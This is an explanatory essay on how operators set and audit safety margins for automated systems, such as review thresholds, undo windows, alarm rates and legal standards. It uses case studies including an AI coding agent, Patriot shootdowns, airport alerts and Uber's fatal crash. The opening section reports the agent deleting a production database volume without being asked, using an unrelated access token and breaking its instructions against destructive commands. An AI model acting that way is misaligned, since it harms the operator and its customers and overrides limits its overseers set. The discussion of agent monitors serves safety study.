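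1. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, which is a separate copy for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. Nobody had asked for a deletion.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains.
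4. It sent one deletion command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The API asked for no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane wrote that the volume also held its own backups, and that the newest copy he could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails.

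He also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation after the event whether or not it describes what led to the command. The explanation does confirm that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. That written instruction was therefore the only margin protecting the database, and the agent did not follow it.

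Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees about the command and the lack of a delay but differs on two points.

The first margin that failed was the limit on the token's authority. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account, and Railway's process for creating tokens had not made the choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment should have stopped the command.

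The other difference concerns the backups. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. He reports that PocketOS got all its data back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive confirmed the recovery, which took 30 minutes once the two men made contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". These accounts all rely on the two companies, not on investigators, but the companies agreed on the outcome even though they had been blaming each other.

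The most obvious missing margin was a delay before deletion. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted volumes immediately. People could make the same mistake without an agent. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer reported deleting the wrong production volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and delayed the deletion of backups too.

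### What an undo is worth

If the operator can reverse a harm, a miss costs less. Let r be the probability that the operator can undo the harm, R the cost of doing so (including the disruption in the meantime), and L_perm the cost if the harm is permanent. The expected loss from a miss is then

L = r × R + (1 − r) × L_perm

In the earlier database example, a review costs $5 and stops 80% of destructive commands, and a permanent deletion costs $50,000. The agent should pause for review when the chance of deletion exceeds one in 8,000. Suppose an undo works 99% of the time and costs $200. The expected loss falls to 0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 50,000 = $698, and the threshold rises to 5 / (0.8 × 698), or about one in 112. The owner can let the agent run commands about 70 times as risky without a review.

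The speed of the undo also matters. If the same undo takes two days and costs $10,000 in lost business, the expected loss is $10,400 and the threshold is only about one in 1,660. PocketOS was closer to this case. Its data was recoverable all along, but more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell Crane that it was, and his customers had already done much of the emergency work. An operator who doesn't know about a backup also can't account for it when setting the threshold.

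An undo window also protects against dangerous commands that a classifier misses. It fails if nobody notices the deletion in time, or if the same command can destroy the saved copy.

### A drone boat under tow

Physical accidents can rarely be undone, although the people involved may be lucky. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reported an accident in a California harbour on 23 June 2025. A support boat was towing an unmanned US Navy vessel out of the harbour when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

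The Navy's preliminary investigation found that the vessel had received an "inadvertent command" to start the engine. The Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. MarineLink later reported a combination of software failures and human error, but it attributed this explanation to one anonymous source, not to the investigators.

The Navy stopped the activity and promised additional safety procedures, but did not name the safeguard that had been missing. A physical lock on the engine during towing would have made a stray command harmless, whatever its source. It would have reduced mission performance very little, because a boat under tow does not need its own engine. If the vessel had no such lock, the accident had more to do with omitting a precaution that had almost no downside than with misjudging a trade-off.

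### Patriot and friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Patriot is a ground-based missile system that classifies radar tracks by criteria programmed into its computer. If the coalition is counted as the operator, both shootdowns harmed the operator's own side.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a British inquiry into the first shootdown. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The display showed it coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, got no reply and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

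The inquiry found eight contributory factors. One was that the classification criteria were "very broad", because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The inquiry wanted much tighter criteria based on the threat from Iraq. This would have been better than demanding more evidence before firing, because excluding weapons Iraq didn't have reduces false alarms without adding misses, provided the intelligence about Iraq's weapons is right.

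The crew had followed the rules for self-defence, but the inquiry concluded that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting seemed to put their own lives at risk, and they had to weigh that against the chance of a mistake.

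The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation as a factor, meaning that the battery was working without a direct connection to its headquarters because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The software did not launch the missile on its own. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

Identification had failed in both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The two modes might have provided less margin than their number suggests, because a power failure could have disabled both.

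According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, the US Central Command investigation blamed the aircraft's faulty transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures when they fired. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed procedures but listed those procedures among the causes.

### How rare targets changed the odds

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined both shootdowns. It described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and noted that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

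Two mistaken shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, or about 0.005%, but those two were 18% of the 11 engagements. There were about 4,600 friendly sorties for every ballistic missile. If each missile and each sortie had the same chance of producing a radar track, a track's features would have to be about 4,600 times as likely for a missile as for a friendly aircraft before the two explanations became equally probable. A protocol designed for a mass attack assumes that a suspicious track is far more likely to be hostile than it was here.

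The Board recommended more operator control, along with better identification and communication. More operator control would achieve little without the other two. The people who shot down the Tornado had a minute to think, and another approval step would have given them no new information about the aircraft.

### Airport alerts and nuisance alarms

The Airport Movement Area Safety System (AMASS), which used radar to warn controllers when aircraft on or near a runway were about to collide, raised too many false alarms. In July 2006, two small airliners nearly collided at Los Angeles when a regional jet strayed onto the runway after landing. The pilot of a departing aircraft pulled up suddenly, at the risk of a stall, and flew over the jet. The clearance was less than 50 feet, according to initial control-tower reports. *Just Seconds From Disaster at LAX*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported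 that a malfunctioning alert system had been partly disabled.

A near-collision in New York a year before the Los Angeles incident is a clearer example of an operator silencing an alert because it was a nuisance, since the malfunction in Los Angeles may not have involved false alarms. In New York, a Boeing 767 taxied in front of a departing cargo plane, which cleared it by about 15 yards. The runway alert system, AMASS, gave no warning. Rosenker, then head of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, told CBS News that heavy rain produces false radar results, so controllers disabled much of the system in such weather to prevent nuisance alarms.

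The threshold rule supports some caution in rain, because a radar signal that could be a raindrop is weaker evidence of a collision. But switching off most of the system means treating its alarms as nearly useless, just when controllers may have trouble seeing the runway. The laboratory finding that people ignore unreliable alarms less when they can check them suggests that alarms are also harder to use well in rain, when checking them is more difficult.

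A less sensitive AMASS setting might have kept some protection, though no threshold can recover information that the radar doesn't provide. AviationPros' *Alarm off During O'Hare Close Call* described a newer system that gave fewer false alarms and worked in bad weather. Seven airports had it, but budget cuts had slowed its installation elsewhere, leaving controllers with an older system they distrusted. The head of the controllers' union at Chicago's O'Hare airport claimed that controllers there almost never switched AMASS on.

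The AMASS alarm did activate in at least one near-collision, an August 2007 incident at Los Angeles that the NTSB (2007) blamed on a controller's failure to coordinate with a colleague.

### Uber's one-second delay

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Although she was a pedestrian, not an operator, the case is relevant because Uber had reduced false alarms by delaying the car's intervention. Herzberg had no say in how Uber set the car's braking and gained nothing from a smoother ride.

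The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the car as a modified Volvo with an experimental driving system that Uber had developed. According to METRO Magazine, the NTSB found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to Smart Cities Dive's summary of the NTSB report, the system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and a built-in delay then held back automatic braking for one second while an alarm alerted the driver to take over.

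Uber's engineers added what they called "action suppression" to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The driver began braking only after the impact.

The delay left 0.2 seconds for braking. Braking at 0.9 g removes about 4 mph in that time, compared with about 24 mph in 1.2 seconds, if the brakes reach full force at once. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so 0.2 seconds of braking removes even less speed. Waiting can be the right choice when a later intervention still works, as in the worked example for ACAS X. Auto GCAS also waits until the last moment, but then pulls up at full strength. Uber's system detected the emergency at about the last moment but then delayed braking.

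The NTSB gave a different account in its preliminary report, which Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) quotes. The agency relied on Uber's statement that emergency braking was off under computer control, to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior", and also stated that the system was not designed to alert the driver. The final report's one-second delay and alarm are more specific, but in both accounts a person was responsible for handling the emergency.

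The safety of the braking delay depended on the driver's attention, but Uber had weakened its checks on that attention. It had removed the second person from the car, and its managers could review drivers' behavior but rarely did. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### Prices and reversibility

The table compares what each operator kept in reserve, what the public record contains about its cost, and whether anyone could reverse the result.

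| Case | Margin missing or too small | Who bore the harm | Cost on record | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Narrow credentials, confirmation, delayed deletion | The company and its customers | None in either company's account | The data, yes; the disruption, no |
| Navy drone boat | The Navy named none | The support boat's captain | None in the Navy's statement | The captain declined treatment, but drowning would have been final |
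| Patriot | Tighter criteria and rules, reliable identification | Three coalition aircrew | None in the public findings | No |
| Airport alerts | The alert, which staff had partly or largely disabled | Nobody | Nuisance alarms in rain, without a price | A collision would not have been |
| Uber | Immediate braking | A pedestrian | A one-second delay, without a price | No |

Uber came closest to writing the trade-off down, since its engineers chose a definite delay of one second for a stated purpose. To judge whether that delay was justified, they would have needed to estimate how many unnecessary stops it prevented for each additional collision it allowed.

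Railway could add a margin after the delete command because keeping the deleted data for 48 hours cost little. The US Army and Uber had no such option. When the harm is permanent, the whole margin has to come before the action, which makes delays and false alarms harder to avoid.

### What case reports leave out

Investigators know the outcome when they judge a decision. The Tornado inquiry could conclude that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, but the Patriot crew didn't know that the track was a Tornado. If it had been a missile, the same delay might have killed them, and a different inquiry might have criticised them for waiting.

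Reports that list many causes also don't show how much each one mattered. The Tornado inquiry didn't assign probabilities to its eight factors, so a planner can't tell whether tighter criteria would have helped more than a working transponder. Fixing whichever factor seems most blameworthy in hindsight may be a poor use of money.

Disasters are also a biased sample. Suppose controllers disable an airport alert during the 10% of hours with heavy rain, and 20% of near-collisions happen in those hours. Near-collisions are then 2.25 times as frequent per hour with the alert off as with it on. But rain also makes it harder to see and stop, so the alert might have prevented some, all or none of the excess. An investigator with only the near-collision reports couldn't calculate even the 2.25 ratio, because the reports omit the uneventful hours.

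The Uber case has the same gap. Smart Cities Dive reports that Uber's cars had 37 crashes in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and were the striking vehicle in only two. Some of the cars may have been hit because they braked unexpectedly, which would have given Uber a safety reason to reduce false alarms. The crash count alone doesn't show whether this happened, and it doesn't include the times the delay prevented a dangerous stop.

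Patriot is the exception, because the Defense Science Board published the number of friendly sorties, but two shootdowns are too few for a precise rate. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700. A single war also can't show how the same settings would perform against an enemy that fired hundreds of missiles.

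## How a margin is justified and audited

To defend a margin to an inspector or a court, an operator needs figures for losses and error rates, which accident reports rarely contain. When the harm includes a death, the loss (L in the threshold rule) is often the hardest of these figures to defend.

### Putting a value on a death

Economists usually price the risk of death with the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental guidance* (2021) defines it as the cost people are willing to bear to reduce their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The department currently uses that figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists $9.1 million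 for 2012. The increase is due to rising prices and real incomes.

The $14.2 million figure is for pricing small risks spread over many people. It doesn't mean that anyone would accept that sum to die, or that rescuers should stop looking for a missing pilot once the search has cost that much.

Suppose a fighter is worth $30 million, an automatic takeover costs $10,000 in lost work, and a takeover prevents 98% of imminent crashes. If a crash also kills the pilot, L is $44.2 million. The system should take over when the chance of a crash exceeds 10,000 / (0.98 × 44,200,000), or about one in 4,300. Halving the value assigned to the pilot's life raises the threshold only to about one in 3,600, because the aircraft accounts for most of the loss. In a light aircraft worth $200,000, the same change would nearly double the threshold.

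### Gross disproportion

These thresholds value a dollar of safety the same as a dollar of lost work. British law requires more of employers, who must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test rests on *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), quotes the Court of Appeal's view that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows. An employer can refuse a practicable precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

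The courts have never defined "grossly", and HSE has no formula for it. Its nuclear inspectors start from factors that HSE proposed to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. For risks to workers, the cost can be up to three times the benefit before it counts as grossly disproportionate. For the public, the factor is two when the risk is low and ten when it is high.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is one in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Using 2003 values, including £1,336,800 per death, HSE puts the benefit of eliminating the risk at £9,283. It then multiplies that figure by ten, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000 to do so.

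The checklist lets the employer count production that a safety measure slows down, so the cost of nuisance interventions belongs in the calculation. Avoided damage to equipment reduces the cost of the measure, while avoided deaths and injuries are benefits, which the factor multiplies. If F is the disproportion factor, the threshold rule becomes

intervene when p > k / [e × (L_property + F × L_people)]

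where k is the cost of intervening and e the share of harms that an intervention prevents. In the fighter example, a factor of three lowers the threshold from one in 4,300 to about one in 7,100. Combining an American value with a British factor is only an illustration, but it shows that gross disproportion has a definite effect on where a monitor should act.

HSE also limits what a calculation can justify. A calculation can't be the whole argument, and it can't justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering. It also can't justify departing from established good practice unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective. If locking a boat's engine during towing is good practice, a low estimated accident rate wouldn't justify leaving out the lock.

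### Whether to state a price at all

Setting an explicit price per death avoided makes inconsistent spending visible. One department may be spending $200 million per death avoided while another refuses a measure that would cost $2 million per death avoided, and moving money from the first to the second would save lives. A fixed limit on risk also implies a price, even if nobody states it.

One objection is that the people at risk may not have consented. The value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay to avoid risks to themselves, but a pilot under orders can't decline an air force's chosen margin, and Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian whom Uber's car killed, never agreed to any price. A defender can reply that the value is used only to decide how much precaution to buy, while a separate rule determines who may face the risk at all. That reply holds only where such a rule exists,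 as with HSE's bar on intolerable risks.

The person who sets the value of a loss may also not be the one who would suffer it. The car-rental firms that relied on PocketOS, for example, had no part in deciding how deletion worked. HSE's accounting rules counter some of this bias by letting an employer set only its own costs against a safety measure, while requiring it to count the benefits to workers, the public and the wider community. Even with a fighter aircraft, the air force sets the value while the pilot risks dying. Asking pilots to approve the figure would be a better safeguard than a more elaborate formula.

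Critics also say that putting a price on guesses makes them look precise. The US Environmental Protection Agency gave this reason in January 2026, when it stopped putting a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that its earlier practice had given the public "a false sense of precision".

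Kip Viscusi, a law professor who helped develop the US government's method of pricing health risks, objected that the change values the lives saved at zero (Carrier Management, 2026). EPA administrator Lee Zeldin wrote that the agency would still consider lives saved when setting pollution limits (ABC News, 2026).

Readers can't check how much weight officials give to a benefit that has no number, though Zeldin may be right about what those officials will consider. Publishing a range would show the uncertainty and still let readers check the decision. HSE expects this of employers who claim that a measure costs too much. It warns that some inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more, so a cost that exceeds the limit by less than that factor is not a compelling reason to refuse the measure.

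### NASA's threshold and goal

A new system may be unable to meet the standard its operator wants in the long run, so NASA sets two levels of risk for crewed spacecraft, a threshold and a goal. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) explains that the threshold is the greatest risk to the crew that NASA will tolerate on early flights, and the goal is the lower risk it expects after years of improvement. NASA's rules don't specify how quickly the tolerable risk must fall from the threshold to the goal, but the programme must keep working on upgrades until it meets the goal.

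A spacecraft that meets the threshold must also be as safe as reasonably practicable. This means that its designers must keep improving its safety until any further gain would require a disproportionate sacrifice in cost, schedule or technical performance.

NASA also keeps part of the permitted risk in reserve for accidents that nobody has thought of or taken seriously enough. Analysts can add up only the failures they know about, and both the Challenger and Columbia disasters came from interactions they had underestimated. Dezfuli and colleagues cite a NASA review which found that early in the space shuttle programme this neglected risk was at least three times as large as the known risk. If the threshold allowed one lost crew in 100 flights and the neglected risk were three times the known risk, only a quarter of the permitted risk would be left for known failures. Analysts would then have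 to show that those failures would cause the loss of a crew less than once in 400 flights. The reserve can shrink as flights reveal problems and engineers fix them.

The company providing the spacecraft has to show that its calculated risk is within the limit, and the NASA programme that set the limit has to show that it left enough in reserve. Each does this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A similar division would suit coding agents, because the developer can measure how many dangerous commands its classifier misses, but only the company using the agent knows what those commands could destroy.

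### From a hazard budget to a learned model

Given a limit on accidents, a machine-learning engineer still has to work out how accurate a neural network must be. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to derive that figure for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a restricted area. A camera on the aircraft films the route ahead, and a neural network detects "No Entry" signs. The full system can also brake automatically, but Pai analyses only the alert.

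The derivation starts with the consequences of failure. Pilots already watch for these signs, so a wrong or missing alert counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of one in 1,000 per flight hour. Pai then uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it. The warning display, the braking controller, other hardware or the learned component could each cause a wrong alert, so they must share this allowance. An earlier safety assessment allowed the learned component four failures in 10,000 flights. Pai assumes that an aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, and so halves this to a limit of two failures per 10,000 signs.

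The tree also separates two ways in which the learned component can fail. It can confirm a sign that isn't there, or fail to confirm one that is. Pai calculates requirements only for missed signs:

1. The aircraft's speed, the pilot's reaction time and the stopping distance leave room for 12 images of each sign.
2. The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, so a miss requires at least seven failures.
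3. If the network misses the sign in each image independently with probability q, the chance of missing it altogether is the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(12 − i), where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12.
4. That sum reaches two in 10,000 when q is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave some room.

If the network is wrong in 10% of images, the chance of missing a sign is about one in 20,000, a quarter of the maximum allowed. The whole system can therefore meet a much stricter requirement than the network's error rate on single images would suggest, provided the network's errors are independent.

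Pai assumes that nothing else on the airfield looks like a "No Entry" sign, and acknowledges that ignoring false detections makes the requirements too optimistic. The same method can set a limit on false detections. Suppose false confirmations are also limited to two taxi operations in 10,000, each taxi operation includes 100 separate sets of 12 images without a sign, and the network wrongly detects a sign in 3.7% of those images.

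| Detections needed to confirm a sign | Missed signs per million | Taxis with a false confirmation, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 12 | about 3 | about 4,400 |
| 6 of 12 | about 50 | about 200 |
| 7 of 12 | about 540 | about 6 |

The budgets allow 200 misses and 200 false alerts per million, and only the middle setting meets both. If only misses had a budget, an engineer would choose the five-detection setting, which would give pilots more than 20 times as many false alerts as the false-alert budget allows.

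The assumption of independent errors is more troublesome. Successive images show the same sign in the same light, so glare that hides it in one will probably hide it in the next. At the extreme, if the network failed in every image of 10% of signs and in none of the others, it would meet the 10% requirement but miss 10% of signs, 500 times the budget. Pai accepts that the errors are not independent and says engineers must verify the system with realistic sequences. An operator should therefore test the system on the whole approach to a sign as well as on individual images.

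Pai also calculates how many test images would confirm the network's error rate. If the measured rate may differ from the true one by more than ε with a probability of at most δ, the required number is

n ≥ ln(2 / δ) / (2 × ε²)

Setting ε to 1.2 percentage points (half the gap between 10% and 12.4%) and δ to one in 1,000 gives 26,393 images. The images must be independent and representative of the airports where the aircraft will operate, so thousands of frames filmed at a few signs would not be enough.

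### How many trials prove a low miss rate

Suppose the operator runs n independent trials, each containing a real hazard, and the monitor catches them all. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The operator needs about 3,000 trials without a miss to show that the miss rate is below one in 1,000. Showing that it is within Pai's budget of two in 10,000 would take about 15,000 complete approaches without a miss. If any misses occur, the operator needs more trials to reach the same conclusion.

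| Misses observed | Trials needed to show a miss rate below one in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,800 |

The tester has to choose the number of trials in advance. A tester who keeps adding trials after each miss until the total looks acceptable has more than a 5% chance of passing a monitor that should fail.

Only dangerous cases count towards these totals. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a coding agent must run about 30 million commands to produce 3,000 natural trials. Testers can plant hazards to save time, but the result then applies only to hazards like the planted ones. For example, repeating one dangerous command 3,000 times would show very little about other dangerous commands.

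Small samples leave much more doubt than a single percentage suggests. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, which corresponds to nine misses. A standard method for calculating a 95% confidence interval, the Wilson score interval, is

[m + z² / 2n ± z × √(m × (1 − m) / n + z² / 4n²)] / (1 + z² / n)

where m is the measured miss rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. For nine misses in 52 cases, it runs from about 9% to 30%. An operator whose agent attempts 100 such actions should therefore plan for anywhere between nine and 30 to get through, with some further variation from chance.

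The false-positive rate is much more certain than the miss rate. If the classifier blocked 40 of 10,000 harmless actions, the confidence interval runs from 0.29% to 0.54%. To estimate a miss rate of around 17% to within five percentage points, Anthropic would need about 220 cases, and to within two points it would need nearly 1,400. More cases wouldn't correct for actions that nobody noticed, because the interval accounts only for sampling error.

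### What an auditor needs

An auditor should be able to recalculate the threshold and check whether the system still runs as its designers tested it, so the operator has to keep a record of more than the final setting.

| Entry | What the operator records | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss values | The cost of each harm and each intervention, who approved it, and who would bear it | The developer chooses figures that favour its product |
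| Base rate | How often the hazard occurs in actual use, and how the operator estimated this | Nobody can predict what share of alarms will be true |
| Error curve | Both error rates at every threshold tested, with the number of cases | A monitor that blocks everything looks perfect |
| Operating point | The threshold in use, the date and the reason for it | Staff change it without knowing what it was for |
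| Sensitivity | How far the best threshold moves when each cost changes | A guess looks like a measurement |
| Overrides and disablements | How often people overrule the system or switch it off, and for how long | The operator counts protection that it doesn't have |
| Change history | Each version of the model, its instructions and its rules | Old test results appear to support a new system |
| Conditions for resetting | The events that require a new calculation | The margin stays the same after conditions have changed |

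Operators and developers seldom publish all of this, and even the ACAS X standard omits the costs behind its decision table.

Sensitivity analysis often shows that many decisions don't depend on the uncertain figures. In the earlier database example, the agent should pause for review when the risk of deletion exceeds one in 8,000. Suppose the costs of a review and a deletion could each be wrong by a factor of three, and reviewers might stop anywhere from 50% to 100% of destructive commands. The threshold could then be as high as one in 560 or as low as one in 90,000. Anywhere in that range, a command with a 1% risk needs a review and one with a one-in-a-million risk doesn't, so the owner needs better estimates only for commands whose risk falls between the two thresholds.

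The record of disabled safeguards should include the reasons as well as the total time. If staff disable an alert mostly in heavy rain, the total does not show that they lack its protection when they may need it most.

For software, the change history has to include the model as well as the code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes US defence guidance, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires teams using AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets used to create or test software. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. The guidance covers software written with AI, but the same record would help an operator that uses a learned monitor. Without that record, an auditor couldn't tell whether 3,000 successful trials applied to the monitor now in service.

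The conditions for resetting the margin include events such as a new model, a new task, a harmful miss, or a new way to undo such a miss. The reset may loosen or tighten the threshold.

Other conditions depend on counts, which can raise false alarms by chance. Suppose an operator expects ten false blocks a week and decides to recalculate after any week with 20 or more. If the blocks occur independently and nothing has changed, a given week has about a 0.3% chance of triggering a recalculation. The chance of at least one over a year is about 16%, which seems acceptable in exchange for early notice of a real change if recalculating takes a day.

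### Finding false alarms in the logs

To estimate the false-positive rate in service, someone has to review the alarms and decide which were wrong. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, present a method for ranking alarms so that reviewers see the likeliest false ones first. They studied monitors that flag unsafe behaviour in an AI agent's record of actions. Across four combinations of monitor and dataset, between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms were for safe behaviour. The monitors' scores were little help in sorting them, because true and false alarms often had similar scores.

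The method learns from a few runs that raised no alarm and that someone has verified as safe, together with alarms that nobody has checked. This is called positive-unlabelled learning because the training data contain confirmed examples of only one class, here safe behaviour. The verified runs were easy for the monitor to classify as safe, whereas the false alarms are safe runs that it misclassified, so a model that learned only the difference between the two sets would repeat the monitor's mistakes.

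To avoid this, Yan and colleagues shift the representations of safe examples towards the boundary where the monitor starts to raise alarms. They also reduce the training penalty on alarms that may be false, so that the model doesn't learn to treat every alarm as unsafe. Models trained from different starting points rank the alarms differently, so the researchers train a final model on the rankings that the others share. Finally, they adjust the order using the alarms' similarities to safe runs and relations to one another.

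When a reviewer could check only 5% of alarms, the method found 33.3% more false ones than the best of eight competing methods of the same type. The four settings contained 510 alarms, and 5% of that is about 26, so the method probably found no more than half a dozen extra. Over the whole queue, its average precision score was 0.64, where 1 is perfect. A random order would score about the same as the share of false alarms, roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so the ranking is useful but far from reliable.

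The ranking changes the order of review but removes no alarms. Operators shouldn't automatically dismiss the alarms at the top, because that would sometimes dismiss a true one. They also shouldn't calculate the false-alarm rate from the top of the queue, because the ranking is designed to put false alarms there. A separate random sample of 100 alarms would estimate the share that are false to within about ten percentage points. Neither the top of the queue nor the random sample would reveal misses, because misses raise no alarm.

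### What standards and law require

The main standards and laws on autonomous systems require developers to explain how they made a system safe, but largely let them choose the numerical margin. The clearest example is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, which requires a safety case for each vehicle that operates without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the current edition, which added self-driving trucks.

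According to UL, ANSI/UL 4600 has no pass mark for safety and doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the standard provides criteria for assessing a safety case without prescribing what the case should look like. An auditor can therefore object that a developer has ignored false alarms or failed to support a claimed miss rate, but can't point to a rate in the standard that the vehicle has exceeded. The standard doesn't cover an ordinary car with automatic emergency braking, because a driver supervises it.

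ISO 21448, whose 2022 edition covers road vehicles, is more relevant to that car. It deals with harm that occurs when nothing has broken, such as when a car brakes because its radar mistakes a steel plate for an obstacle. The manufacturer has to decide for itself how much risk may remain, set targets for the tests that will check it, and look for dangerous situations that its engineers haven't anticipated. Pai found that published examples of such targets for pedestrian detection give little explanation of how the numbers follow from a safety objective. The runway example is meant to supply that step.

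The EU AI Act is binding law, and its requirements for high-risk systems produce something close to an audit record. Providers must test a system against metrics and probability thresholds chosen beforehand, state its accuracy in the instructions, and design it to keep logs automatically. People must be able to oversee the system and stop it. But the Act does not specify how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed hazard.

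Few of the systems discussed so far have to meet those requirements. The Act excludes military systems, leaves cars and civil aircraft mostly to their own safety laws, and does not list ordinary coding agents among its high-risk uses. The requirements are also not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

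The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), sets guidelines to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, with particular attention to unintended engagements. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 version's definition of an unintended engagement, which covers damage to people or objects that the operators did not intend to target and so would include damage to a friendly aircraft.

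Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment unless it is exempt, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates Autonomy in Weapons System directive*. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend a site against sudden or massed attacks, which could include a battery like Patriot. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that commanders and operators must still use appropriate care and follow weapon safety rules. Breaking Defense described the 2023 changes as mostly clarifications, including a flowchart for approval decisions and a working group to oversee the process.

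A goal of minimising failures doesn't determine how long a crew should wait before firing at a missile that may be about to kill them. The directive gives officials a process for approving the waiting time, which they could base on the harms and error rates in an audit record.

The directive is also due to change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July. With annual reviews, two weapons approved a year apart may have had to meet different rules, so the audit record should state which version of the directive officials applied.
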